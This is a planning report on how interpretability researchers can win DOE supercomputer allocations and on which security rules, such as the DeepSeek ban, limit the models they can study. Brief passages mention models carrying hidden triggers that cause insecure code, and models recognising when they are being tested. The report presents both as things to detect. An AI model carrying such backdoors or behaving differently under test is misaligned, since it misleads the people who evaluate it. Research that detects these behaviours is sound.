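INCITE accepts proposals from universities, laboratories, companies and government agencies in any country, regardless of who funds them, subject to security rules on people and data. A company that wants to keep its results private can also apply, but must pay the full cost of its computing.

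A proposal contains up to 15 pages of argument and a table of milestones. Outside scientists (109 in the 2026 round) judge its potential impact, which is the most important criterion. They sit on panels by discipline, and a separate panel for data and AI also reads some proposals. Staff at Oak Ridge and Argonne then assess whether the team's software is ready for the machine, and a committee of facility managers makes the final choice.

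INCITE (2025) announced 75 awards from 143 proposals for 2026, a success rate of 52 per cent. That rate overstates a newcomer's chances because it includes renewals of existing awards. Berrill and colleagues, who count 142 proposals, report that 19 of 20 renewals succeeded, compared with 56 of 122 new proposals (46 per cent). The reviewers considered 88 per cent of all proposals worthy of an award, so roughly 50 worthy proposals received none.

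Competition for INCITE time has grown. In the 2024 round, INCITE received 108 proposals and made 75 awards, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*. Applicants for 2026 asked for 2.2 times as much Frontier time and 1.8 times as much Aurora time as INCITE had available.

Winners submit a progress report every quarter and answer an annual survey. Teams with multi-year projects must also apply for renewal each year and report their hours used, job sizes and milestones met. Each project gets a staff scientist who knows the machine, which would be valuable to a group that has never used AMD or Intel GPUs.

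### The size of an award

Collecting 3 billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking and training a moderate-sized dictionary on them would take about 410 node-hours on Frontier, assuming the nodes run at a tenth of peak speed. The median INCITE award on Frontier for 2026 was 700,000 node-hours, enough for about 1,700 such studies.

INCITE warns that a request below a fifth of the average award may be too small. Based on the 2026 averages, that threshold is about 165,000 node-hours on Frontier and 174,000 on Aurora. INCITE does not apply it rigidly, since a catalysis team at the University of California, Los Angeles, received 150,000 Aurora node-hours for 2026. Even that award would be enough for more than a thousand one-layer studies on Aurora.

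A group could make its project bigger by training more dictionaries. Training SAEs with ten seeds for every layer of Kimi, plus a cross-layer transcoder, would take only about 97,000 Frontier node-hours. Very wide SAEs for every layer would take about 480,000, but they may be little better than ordinary ones, so a group that chose them to make its project large enough for INCITE would use most of its award on its least promising experiment.

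Several groups could instead propose a shared collection of dictionaries for Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. Training SAEs with ten seeds for every layer and one cross-layer transcoder per model would take roughly 390,000 Frontier node-hours if the code ran at 10 per cent of peak. At 30 per cent it would take 130,000, so even this project could fall below the threshold with efficient code.

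INCITE encourages proposals in which a research community agrees on one plan. It discourages "umbrella" proposals, which combine projects without a clear connection. The groups would therefore need a common question, such as which latents recur across seeds and models, and a plan in which each part helps to answer it.

INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* allows two exceptions to the size threshold. One is for computer science that needs a large part of the machine for a short time. The other is for projects that can show they need some other feature of the facility.

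A cross-layer transcoder for Kimi might qualify under the first exception. Training it on a fifth of Frontier, or about 1,970 nodes, would take around 30 hours, which fits into three jobs at the 12-hour limit. The group would have to show that training still works well with about 34 copies of the transcoder running in parallel.

### Proving that the project needs the machine

INCITE looks for work that researchers can't do anywhere else. As a guide, a project should use about 20 per cent or more of a machine's computing, memory, network or disk, or need hardware that only a leadership facility has. One copy of Kimi K2 Thinking occupies a two-thousandth of Frontier, and activations from all its layers would fill less than half a per cent of the file system.

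Berrill and colleagues say many small runs can count as one large campaign if the team would otherwise wait far too long for its results and has software to manage all the runs. INCITE will probably reject the proposal if a smaller computer could finish the separate runs in a reasonable time.

This makes a harvest harder to justify. Nearly 400 copies of the model on a fifth of Frontier would process text almost 400 times as fast as one copy, so a graph of the harvest's performance would look excellent. But the copies scale this well because they never communicate, which is also why Goodfire needed only ten separate nodes and one night. A transcoder would be easier to justify because its parts must exchange data throughout training.

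INCITE also asks for evidence that the software is ready. Applicants should measure the speed of the program they intend to use on the machine they are requesting. They can test weak scaling, in which the amount of work grows with the number of nodes, or strong scaling, in which the total work stays fixed as nodes are added.

A weak-scaling test of a harvest might process 10 million tokens on five Frontier nodes, 100 million on 50 and 1 billion on 500. If scaling were perfect, each run would take about 14 minutes at a tenth of peak speed. The three runs would use about 130 node-hours in total, and loading the weights could nearly double that.

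Some of INCITE's other requirements would affect an interpretability project directly:

- The test should include writing the output to disk. A harvest that looks fast without saving its activations proves little.
- Applicants have to explain why they leave any of a node's GPUs idle, as a group running Kimi K2 Thinking on Aurora might.
- A project that needs more than 1 petabyte of working storage must justify it. Uncompressed activations from all of Kimi's layers take up 2.6.
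- The main researchers should already be in place. A plan to hire someone who knows supercomputers counts against a team.

On the 2027 application form, applicants also state whether their project needs special services, such as on-demand or near-real-time computing. A group that plans to steer a model interactively should say so, but this doesn't guarantee that the facilities will provide the service.

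### Eight months between proposal and first job

The 2027 INCITE call opened on 8 April 2026 and closed on 15 June. Applicants were due to hear the results in November. Berrill and colleagues give the start date as 1 February 2027, seven and a half months after the deadline.

The general release of DeepSeek V4 Pro came out within ten weeks of the deadline, as did GLM-5.3 and probably Kimi K3. No outside group could have included a performance test of these models in its proposal. A group could have tested Kimi K2 Thinking instead, but that model would be well over a year old when the work began. A three-year award would end in early 2030.

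A project can change direction, but INCITE's *Renewal Preparation Instructions for Authors* asks teams to discuss significant changes with the programme's manager before they apply for renewal, and to supply new performance data if they adopt new software. Moving from Kimi K2 Thinking to the larger Kimi K3, which has a different residual stream, would probably require both.

A group could reduce the risk by describing its target model as, for example, the largest open-weight MoE model that fits on 20 nodes. It would run its performance tests on an existing model and name that model as the fallback. If the proposal named no fallback, reviewers could reasonably object that they don't know what they are approving.

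The delay matters more for some research questions than for others. A study of whether different seeds produce the same latents is still useful when its model is two years old. But results from an old model may be of little use for learning how the newest models recognise safety tests, and for that kind of project INCITE's calendar is a strong reason to apply to another programme.

### Has INCITE supported this kind of research?

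The awards listed by INCITE (2026) appear to include no project on language model interpretability or AI safety. That list covers only one programme in one year, and INCITE's 2024 and 2025 lists or ALCC's lists may include such a project. INCITE also doesn't list rejected proposals, so safety researchers may not have applied.

Several of the 2026 projects do involve large language models:

| Project | Lead institution | Node-hours | Connection to interpretability |
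|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT | Argonne | 3 million Aurora, 75,000 Polaris | trains and evaluates models for science |
| Clinical language model | Lawrence Berkeley | 700,000 Frontier, 100,000 Aurora | will develop ways to explain the model's behaviour to doctors |
| Mechanistic language model for biology | Oak Ridge | 750,000 Frontier | will fine-tune a 400-billion-parameter open-weight model |

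The clinical project comes closest. Silvia Crivelli's team has trained models with 1.6 and 13.6 billion parameters on the health records of US veterans. It now plans a 100-billion-parameter model that can read much longer records, partly to identify patients at risk of suicide. The team promises explanation methods so that doctors can see how the model behaves. Explanation is one part of this medical project, and an interpretability group would probably do well to present its work to INCITE's reviewers as part of a larger project too.

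Crivelli's team also shows that awards can grow. Crivelli Group's *Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment (INCITE) Program* mentions an earlier award of 200,000 Frontier node-hours for clinical language models. That award is well below the range INCITE now expects, but above the 165,000 node-hours at which a request would look too small.

"Mechanistic" in the biology project's title refers to the workings of cells, which the model will learn about from data on genes and proteins, rather than to interpretability. Similarly, an Oak Ridge project with "trustworthy" in its title builds AI models of turbulence. The biology project is still a useful precedent, because it will fine-tune Llama 4 Maverick on Frontier and then apply reinforcement learning, two of the harder jobs a safety group would want to run.

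Very few of the 2026 INCITE projects are in computer science. One is AuroraGPT, and another is a JPMorgan Chase study of a quantum algorithm, which has 200,000 node-hours on Aurora and 40,000 on Polaris. That study uses a supercomputer to study how a different kind of computing behaves and has no direct application in physics or medicine, so an interpretability group could cite it as evidence that INCITE accepts projects with such aims.

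### The early-career track

INCITE sets aside 10 per cent of its time for researchers who earned their doctorates within the past ten years and have never led an INCITE project. Interpretability is a young field, so many of its researchers could qualify. The doctorate requirement excludes doctoral students and people at non-profit groups who don't have the degree.

Reviewers judge early-career proposals by the same standard as the others, and the committee then separately considers those that meet it. For 2026, Berrill and colleagues count 37 early-career applicants and 13 awards (the official announcement gives 14). About 35 per cent therefore succeeded, compared with 51 per cent of the other new proposals, assuming none of the 37 was a renewal. Reviewers rated 33 of the 37 highly enough to be eligible, so most of the unsuccessful applicants lost to other good proposals.

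INCITE's early-career track doesn't solve the size problem. The ten early-career projects on Frontier received 19 per cent of the 37 million node-hours INCITE awarded there, an average of about 700,000 each. The seven on Aurora averaged about 540,000.

### Does safety research fit ALCC?

DOE's Advanced Scientific Computing Research office (ASCR) runs ALCC and selects the projects itself. The programme has three stated priorities: high-risk, high-payoff research directly related to DOE's mission, responses to national emergencies, and projects that bring new kinds of researchers to leadership computers.

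The last of these fits an interpretability project best. Interpretability researchers rarely use DOE supercomputers, and a group that published working harvesting code for Frontier or Aurora would make the machines accessible to others. The link to DOE's mission is harder to show. A proposal to find deceptive behaviour in a Chinese chatbot might seem remote from energy research. A study of whether an open-weight model reasons reliably about chemistry or reactor safety would be easier to defend, particularly if DOE's scientists already use that model or the Genesis Mission plans to.

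This framing might force the group to collect activations from scientific texts when it would rather study deception. It can reduce this problem by choosing methods that work for both. The same SAE could help explain why a model invents a chemical property and show whether it recognises a safety test, if the training data include enough of both kinds of text.

ALCC's call gives no minimum award, but ALCC projects are probably large too. ALCF's *Department of Energy announces 25 projects awarded access to Argonne supercomputers* reports 25 ALCC projects on Aurora and Polaris in one round. If ALCC's share of Aurora is 10 to 30 per cent and all 25 projects use it, the average project gets between 200,000 and 600,000 node-hours. A request for 100,000 would be small for ALCC, but more plausible there than at INCITE.

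The 2026–27 call, issued in November 2025, introduced awards of up to three years, which require a renewal proposal each year. It also dropped the preliminary proposal, so applying now takes one proposal instead of two. Neither the call nor the award announcement gives the number of unsuccessful applicants, so they don't provide a success rate to compare with INCITE's.

ALCC also takes back a percentage of each project's unused hours on 1 November and 1 March. A group that began in July and spent four months porting its code would lose part of its award just as the code became ready to run. It should therefore port the code before applying.

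### Discretionary time

Researchers can request discretionary time on Frontier and Aurora year-round, according to OLCF's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering*. Each facility's directors decide on requests without waiting for an annual competition. Many of these awards help teams port software and collect performance data for an INCITE proposal.

These awards run to thousands of node-hours, which is small for either machine but ample for a study of one layer. If INCITE's 37 million node-hours were 60 per cent of Frontier's allocatable time for 2026, the discretionary share was about 6 million, and a one-layer study would use less than a ten-thousandth of it. But the facilities also use this share for their own strategic programmes, so a safety group would compete with projects that facility managers want for other reasons.

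The webinar gives no success rate, fixed length or reporting schedule for discretionary awards. When applying, a group should agree the length and reporting schedule with the facility and ask whether it can use the time for a complete study. If the facility sees the award only as preparation for INCITE, a group that does not intend to apply to that programme may have a weaker case.

### NERSC and the National AI Research Resource

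NERSC, the DOE computing centre at Berkeley that runs Perlmutter, has a smaller competition called AI for Science. Its 2026 call offers projects up to 10,000 GPU node-hours initially, and more if they use those well. Applicants don't need to be current NERSC users. If Perlmutter ran at a tenth of its peak speed, a one-layer study of Kimi K2 Thinking would take about 520 node-hours, so the maximum initial award would cover about 19 such studies.

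Reviewers consider a project's scientific importance, feasibility and relevance to DOE, and the team's record and ability to use Perlmutter at scale. The call asks for expertise in a scientific field and results from an initial trial. A project purely about AI safety would probably struggle, but one that examined how a model represents proteins or materials could fit. Proposals submitted by 30 April 2026 received full consideration, and NERSC accepts later ones until it runs out of computing time to award. All awards end on 19 January 2027, so a late applicant would have only a few months. Winners must report their progress and results to NERSC.

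The National AI Research Resource is a better fit for the subject. The US National Science Foundation leads it, and government agencies and companies contribute computers, data and models for researchers in the United States. It began as a pilot in January 2024, and safe, secure and trustworthy AI was among the first topics it supported, so a safety group wouldn't have to present its work as chemistry or energy research.

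The model's size is again the difficulty, because the group needs enough GPUs at once as well as enough GPU-hours in total. For Kimi K2 Thinking with packed weights, the group should look for 16 NVIDIA H100s or the equivalent in a single job. The computers on offer change over time, and if the programme can't provide that many GPUs, the group could develop its methods on a smaller model there and use discretionary time at DOE to study Kimi.

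### From a first award to a large one

Suppose a university group wants to study one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking and, if the results are good, train dictionaries for the whole model. It could ask Oak Ridge for 3,000 discretionary node-hours on Frontier:

| Use | Frontier node-hours |
|---|---|
| Porting and debugging | 500 |
| One harvest, at 5% of peak speed | 700 |
| Eight SAEs with 131,072 latents | 490 |
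| Twenty two-hour steering sessions | 200 |
| Scaling test, including loading weights | 240 |
| Reserve for a second harvest | 870 |

This award has the strongest case of any in the sequence because it has no annual deadline and provides enough compute for a publishable study, even if the group never wins another award. The main objection is the porting work, which isn't worthwhile for a single harvest that rented GPUs could do cheaply. Porting makes more sense if the group expects to continue on a DOE machine, since it will need the port and the performance data for its next application.

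The group should also start early on its user agreement. INCITE requires each institution on a project to sign one with the facility, and a delay can put an award at risk. A small non-profit without a legal department might need longer than a university.

After the pilot, the group could ask ALCC for about 100,000 node-hours to train a cross-layer transcoder and SAEs for every layer with ten seeds. By then it would have working code, measured speeds and a first result. But ALCC might consider the topic too far from DOE's mission, and the group would have to use its hours steadily to keep them. If the pilot found that the latents change from seed to seed or have little effect when used for steering, the group should fix the method before it applies for 30 times as much computing.

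Going through all three programmes in sequence would take about three years. A group that received discretionary time in January 2027 could finish its pilot that summer, apply to ALCC's next call in the winter and begin the larger project in July 2028. If it used a year of results to apply to INCITE in June 2029, that award would start in early 2030, when few researchers would still want to study the model they had chosen in 2027.

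Going straight from the pilot to INCITE saves two years. If the dates stay about the same, the group would have to apply by June 2027 to start in early 2028. Berrill and colleagues advise requesting discretionary time at least two months before INCITE's deadline, but a group new to AMD GPUs should allow much more. If it received discretionary time in January, it would have five months to port its code, run the tests and write the proposal.

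INCITE is worth that effort mainly for a consortium that wants to build and publish dictionaries for several models. The consortium would get up to three years of computing and a specialist at the facility, and many other researchers could use the results. It would need a request large enough to be credible, a reason why rented GPUs won't do, and a plan that would still be worth carrying out after newer models are released. A single group that lacks any of these would do better to apply for an ALCC renewal.

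## Which users and which models do security rules exclude?

El Capitan does classified work and is closed to almost all outside researchers. Frontier and Aurora accept users from universities, companies and non-profit groups, but those users may not be allowed to load the model they want to study. A federal order of July 2026 bans DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies' computers. It doesn't name Moonshot AI's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM or Alibaba's Qwen, so each laboratory's security officials decide whether to allow those models.

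### El Capitan and its unclassified sibling

El Capitan belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. It spent its first months on the CZ, an unclassified Livermore network open to outside collaborators. Administrators got access in June 2024 and the first CZ users followed, according to *El Capitan System Readiness*. Livermore accepted the machine that October. In January 2025, Livermore Vine's *The fastest in the world* reported that the laboratory was still testing it and expected to deploy it for classified work in March.

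El Capitan has since moved, and LLNL's *New Account Setup* now lists it in the Secure Computing Facility, the laboratory's classified environment. A study of a public model doesn't need a classified system, and even a researcher with a security clearance would probably need the laboratory's permission to take results out.

Tuolumne, a smaller machine with the same chips as El Capitan, remains unclassified, and LLNL's *Scaling El Capitan* (2025) describes its purpose as open science. It has 1,152 nodes, about a tenth as many. LLNL sets aside 44 of them for debugging and 1,100 for ordinary jobs, enough to hold about 200 copies of Kimi K2 Thinking in BF16. A one-layer study of that model would take about 160 node-hours at a tenth of peak speed, compared with 410 on Frontier. vLLM also supports Tuolumne's chips better than Frontier's, so the machine suits this work well.

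Getting time on Tuolumne is harder. Livermore's own researchers compete once a year for Grand Challenge awards, which also cover the older Lassen and two clusters, Dane and Ruby, and winners have to reapply each year. The largest awards are up to 200,000 node-hours and the smaller ones 25,000 to 50,000, according to LLNL. Even 25,000 node-hours would be enough for about 150 one-layer studies on Tuolumne. Reviewers consider a project's fit with the laboratory's strategy and how much it involves outside collaborators.

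Livermore projects with outside collaborators can also buy blocks of computing time from the lab. Alternatively, they can help pay for a machine and receive a share of its time for as long as the machine runs.

Either way, an outside safety researcher needs a Livermore scientist who wants to work on the project. Harshitha Menon, who co-wrote the poster on steering small language models, would be an obvious person to approach. A group without such a contact would do better to apply to Frontier or Aurora.

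The NNSA's other unclassified machines at Livermore are less useful. Dane and Ruby have no GPUs, and Tuolumne replaced Lassen as the laboratory's main unclassified system. RZAdams, a third system in the El Capitan family, is on a more restricted unclassified network.

### Approval for people and projects

Frontier and Aurora users don't need a security clearance, but each person needs the facility's approval, and so does the project. Four steps can cause delays:

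- The researcher's institution signs a user agreement, unless it already has one.
- Each user proves their identity and receives a token that generates login codes. Colleagues can't share an account while one of them waits.
- DOE reviews foreign nationals before they can use even its unclassified computers. Citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea should expect the closest scrutiny, including those who work at American universities.
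- The laboratory checks whether the project involves export-controlled information, which US law restricts foreigners from receiving even inside the United States.

As a planning assumption, a US citizen at a university with an existing agreement might need two or three weeks, while a foreign national at a non-profit group new to DOE should allow several months. The group can shorten the wait by starting the agreement and the personal applications before it hears about its award.

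INCITE accepts proposals from any country but doesn't guarantee every team member an account. If one member can't get an account, the others could run the harvest and copy the dictionary to a computer the whole team can use.

The export-control review should be easy for most interpretability projects, because published weights and public web text generally fall outside the controls. Unpublished reactor designs may be controlled, so a group that studies reactor safety to make its proposal more relevant to DOE should use published texts.

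The machines operate under DOE Moderate security controls, the middle of three federal levels. These controls, which OLCF applies to both Frontier and the newer Lux, permit export-controlled software and data. They probably add no waiting time beyond the checks on people and projects. OLCF plans to add stricter controls to Lux that would also permit health records and information covered by arms-trade rules. A group collecting activations from patients' conversations with a chatbot would need those stricter controls.

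### DOE's ban on DeepSeek

DOE restricted DeepSeek well before the federal order. In August 2025, the University of Idaho blocked it on campus to remain eligible for federal research money. Ewart and Nomura (2025) told employees in *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025* that DOE guidance prohibited the company's products, including downloadable weights, on devices DOE owns, anything purchased with DOE funds, and anything connected to a DOE network "either directly or indirectly".

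Read literally, the memo's last category includes a campus computer that a researcher uses to log in to Frontier. The memo is a university's summary, so DOE's own wording may differ. A group that studies DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cluster should ask the facility before connecting from that cluster.

Ordinary staff could not download DeepSeek or enter DOE data into it. However, FedScoop's *Department of Energy national labs studied DeepSeek, and ‘positives’ may be approved* reported that DOE had let two laboratories test the model under controlled, documented conditions. Bridget Carper, the department's deputy chief information officer, didn't name the laboratories but said there was "value in testing the open models".

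These tests show that DOE has accepted research as a reason to run a banned model, but not that an outside group could get the same permission or that either laboratory used a supercomputer.

### The federal order of July 2026

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) extended the ban to all federal civilian agencies, which include DOE. Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the order on 24 July 2026, but DHS did not make it public until 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order does not cover classified national security systems, but IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence have issued their own orders for those.

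A group should assume the order applies to Frontier and Aurora, because DOE owns both machines and contractors run the laboratories for it. According to the law firm Wiley in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), the usual federal contract clauses forbid contractors to use DeepSeek in their work for civilian agencies. Contractors that find they have used it must report this within three business days. A university with only a user agreement may not count as a contractor, but one with a DOE subcontract could have the same duties.

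The order also covers outside products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) points out that this makes the civilian order broader than the other two. The phrase clearly covers a DeepSeek model that another company has fine-tuned or compressed, but several cases that matter to interpretability are less clear:

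- Kimi K2 Thinking has its own weights, but its design closely follows DeepSeek V3's, and its files appear to include loading code adapted from DeepSeek's.
- vLLM can use GPU kernels that DeepSeek published.
- An SAE trained on DeepSeek's activations contains none of the model's weights, but it couldn't exist without the model.

Using a published design seems a much weaker connection than copying weights. Yuan and colleagues ran their Kimi-like test model on Frontier in 2025, before the order. A cautious security officer might still object to the code, and a group could offer to load Kimi with its own code instead. The group should also ask whether it may train an SAE on a DOE machine if it plans to collect the activations from DeepSeek on rented GPUs.

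Researchers would need DOE to request an exception for them, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, would decide. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that requests were due within 60 days of the order. That period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public learned of the ban. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* instead says that agencies must apply 60 days in advance, in which case DOE could still apply. Agencies also have to give a compelling reason, such as harm to an essential mission. DHS will review the order within a year, but it would be risky to build a proposal around DeepSeek V4 Pro in the hope that the order will change.

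### Online services and downloaded weights

Most of the government's concerns are about DeepSeek's online service. It stores data on servers in China, collects personal information when people create accounts, and receives everything they type. In The Argonaut's *University of Idaho bans DeepSeek on campus* (2025), Dan Ewart, the university's chief information officer, gave a similar reason for the ban, saying that the university loses control of any information it puts into the online model.

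Running downloaded weights avoids this because the prompts stay on the machine. Two smaller risks remain. The files may come with harmful code, and the developer may have trained the model to misbehave, for example by writing insecure programs, when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

An interpretability group can largely control the risks from malicious code in a model's files and hidden triggers in its weights. It can download the weights in a format that stores only numbers, read the loading code before running it, and work offline. A hidden trigger does little damage if researchers record activations and never run the programs the model writes. It could do more if they let the model act as an agent with access to files.

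These are good arguments for a request to use Kimi, but they don't overcome the DeepSeek ban. Crowell & Moring report that the order identifies DeepSeek's free open-source models as a threat, and DHS's concerns include possible malware in the models themselves. The guidance that Ewart and Nomura described also covered downloaded weights.

### Who decides on Kimi, GLM and Qwen?

DeepSeek is the only Chinese model the DHS order names, according to CyberScoop. In a September 2026 advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai, of copying American models on an industrial scale by training on their outputs. The advisory didn't ban the companies' models.

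The Department of Energy's general AI policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (approved December 2025), does not apply when people use generative AI for basic or applied research. It also states that it is not meant to restrict foundational research on such models. But the exemption removes only that policy's own requirements, so existing security rules and the later DHS order still apply.

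The policy assigns decisions about the open-source models it does cover to a site's chief information security officer or authorizing official, the person who formally accepts the risk of running a system. A research group should expect the same officials to decide whether Kimi can run on Frontier or Aurora. The group can start by asking the facility's user support staff, who can pass on the request.

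The group should do this before it ports any code or submits a proposal, and get the answer in writing. Its request should identify the exact model files, explain where the loading code came from, and state whether the model will only read text or also act as an agent. It should also mention any plan to fine-tune the model or publish a dictionary, because approval to run the original weights may not cover either.

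Permission to use a Chinese-developed model might be withdrawn before a project ends. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees urged the government to ban all such models from its systems and from federal contract work, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The Trump administration has so far been more cautious. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that officials were discussing disclosure rules for companies, partly to avoid new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing.

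A wider ban could still allow safety research. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a Defense Department ban on AI from China and three other countries, with case-by-case waivers for research and evaluation. TechRadar's *New bill could see DeepSeek and Chinese AI models banned in government* reports that a 2025 bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would also allow exemptions, most likely for research or testing.

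Interpretability researchers have a good case for such a waiver. The House report warns that Chinese models may acquire functions that conventional security tests miss, and looking for hidden functions is one of the main reasons to study a model's activations. But a waiver can take months, and a group could lose access to Kimi while it waits. The group should keep copies of its code and trained dictionaries outside DOE, and name a non-Chinese model as a fallback in any multiyear proposal.

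### The largest alternatives

The table lists some of the largest open-weight models from American and European developers. The harvest estimates assume 3 billion tokens on Frontier at 10 per cent of peak speed. The node counts assume BF16 weights that fill at most 85 per cent of the memory.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Frontier nodes | Node-hours for harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
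| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI, France | 675 billion | 41 billion | 4 | 450 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, US | 405 billion | 405 billion | 2 | 4,400 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta, US | 400 billion | 17 billion | 2 | 190 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | about 120 billion | 5 billion | 1 | 56 |

Llama 3.1 405B is dense, so it would probably run closer to 30 per cent of peak and take about 1,500 node-hours. DOE facilities' inference services already offer all four models, so they should be much easier to get approved than Kimi.

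Mistral Large 3 is the best substitute for most studies of large MoE models. It has about two thirds as many parameters as Kimi K2 Thinking, but more active parameters. However, it is less than a quarter of the size of Kimi K3, so a group can't use it to find out whether a behaviour appears only in the largest or newest models. A group studying that question will have to rent GPUs if the laboratory refuses permission for Kimi.

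## Do the new AI supercomputers and the Genesis Mission change the answer?

One node of Lux, the AI supercomputer that Oak Ridge opened to users in November 2026, can hold all of Kimi K2 Thinking's weights in BF16, which take five nodes on Frontier. Lux removes many technical obstacles to an interpretability study, but most safety groups will find it harder to get time there than on Frontier. Half of its hours go to the Genesis Mission, DOE's programme for AI in science. The other half is for paid use, and the smallest purchase would cover thousands of one-layer studies. DOE has announced several larger machines, but none seems to be open yet.

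### The Genesis Mission and its partners

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. DOE is to link its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in one platform, then use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, lists the order's priority fields as advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. The programme treats AI mainly as a tool for these fields. DOE now calls AI "Super Intelligence", according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026), so "SI" often replaces "AI" in its recent documents.

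The mission began without additional funding. Lockwood points out that the $320 million DOE attached to it in December 2025 included existing programmes, and he believes a $293 million funding call in March 2026 also drew on other research budgets. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reports that the White House's science adviser announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments in July 2026, though it is unclear how much of this is new money.

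DOE usually buys a supercomputer and then decides who may use it, but for its new AI machines, companies pay part of the cost and receive part of the computing time. UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle* describes this arrangement as "shared investments and shared computing power". AMD is co-investing in Lux, one of two machines in a $1 billion deal with DOE.

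The main attraction is speed. DOE announced Lux and a larger machine, Discovery, on the same day in October 2025. Lux opened less than 13 months later. Discovery, which Electronics360 says DOE is buying in the traditional way, is not due until 2028. In exchange for the faster start, DOE has fewer computing hours to give to public research.

### What fits on one Lux node

Lux has a little over 500 nodes, about a twentieth as many as Frontier, but each Lux node is far more powerful. The Lux figures below come from OLCF, except for the BF16 rate, which is estimated as half the FP8 rate.

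| Per node | Lux | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 AMD MI355X | 4 AMD MI250X, which act as 8 GPUs |
| HBM | 2.3 TB (8 × 288 GB) | 512 GB |
| Peak memory speed | 64 TB per second | 12.8 TB per second |
| Peak BF16 rate | about 20 petaflops | about 1.5 petaflops |
| Peak network speed | 400 GB per second | 100 GB per second |
| Flash storage | over 24 TB | 3.8 TB |

The whole machine peaks at 20 exaflops in FP8 and 40 in FP4.

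Kimi K2 Thinking takes 2.05 TB in BF16, or 89 per cent of a Lux node's memory, which would leave about 32 GB on each GPU. If the software splits every layer across the eight GPUs, each GPU normally keeps its own copy of the attention cache, which takes an estimated 18 GB for 262,144 tokens. The remaining 14 GB has to hold temporary results, the activations waiting to be saved and the communication library's buffers. Harvesting activations should work with smaller batches, but the group would have to watch its memory use closely.

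At 8 bits, the weights take about 1.04 TB and leave more than half the node's memory free. With the released INT4 weights, one node could run two copies of the model on four GPUs each. Kimi K3, at about 1.5 TB in its released format, also fits on one node, but would need at least four on Frontier. Because Lux's GPUs support the 4-bit and 8-bit formats, a group could study Kimi K3 much as Moonshot AI released it, if AMD's software has working kernels for the model.

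Keeping a model on one node makes programming much simpler, and the group can use the same eight-GPU layout as Goodfire. AMD offers vLLM packages for this generation of GPUs but not for Frontier's. For steering with a single prompt, reading the BF16 weights takes at least 1 millisecond per token, compared with at least 5 on Frontier. Merging results between GPUs will add to both times.

Collecting 3 billion activations from Kimi and training a dictionary with 131,072 latents would take about 31 node-hours on Lux at a tenth of peak speed, compared with about 410 on Frontier. Newer GPUs often reach a smaller share of their peak speed until programmers have tuned the software, so 60 node-hours might be a safer estimate. Updating all the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take at least seven nodes on Lux, instead of 32 on Frontier.

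### Models that stay loaded

Lux has two systems for assigning nodes. Slurm runs batch jobs, as it does on Frontier. Kubernetes, which companies use to run online services, keeps a program running and restarts it if it crashes. OLCF says it will adjust the number of nodes under each system according to demand and may reserve some for persistent services.

Kubernetes could solve much of the queueing problem in interactive research. A group could keep Kimi loaded on one Lux node for as long as it needed, without the time limits on Frontier and Aurora. Running one node all year uses 8,760 node-hours, or 0.25 per cent of Lux's annual total. OLCF would still have to approve such a service, and several groups would probably need to share it to justify the idle time.

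Lux and Frontier share the Orion file system. OLCF suggests creating data on Frontier and training on it with Lux, but an interpretability group with time on both machines should probably collect activations on Lux and train its SAEs on Frontier. The language model benefits most from Lux's large memory, whereas an SAE with 131,072 latents fits on half of one Frontier card. The activations could stay on Orion, so the group wouldn't have to move any data between sites.

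### Who can get time on Lux

Lux supplies 3.5 million node-hours a year. Half are for the Genesis Mission, and OLCF describes the other half as paid access for public and private partners. AMD will use some of that second half for its own development and testing. This split, as OLCF describes it, leaves no separate share for INCITE, ALCC or director's discretionary projects, the usual ways to get time on Frontier.

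#### The paid half

A customer must commit to at least 175,000 node-hours every six months, enough to run 40 nodes continuously. Projects can start in any month and last from six months to five years. Customers can use their hours for jobs of any size, down to a single node.

The table compares the minimum with some possible studies of Kimi K2 Thinking. All except the server use 3 billion tokens and assume a tenth of peak speed.

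| Use | Lux node-hours | How many fit in the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer harvest and dictionary | 31 | about 5,600 |
| SAEs for all 61 layers, ten seeds each | 2,900 | 60 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 4,600 | 38 |
| One node kept running for a year | 8,760 | 20 |
| SAEs with 16.8 million latents for all layers | 36,000 | almost 5 |

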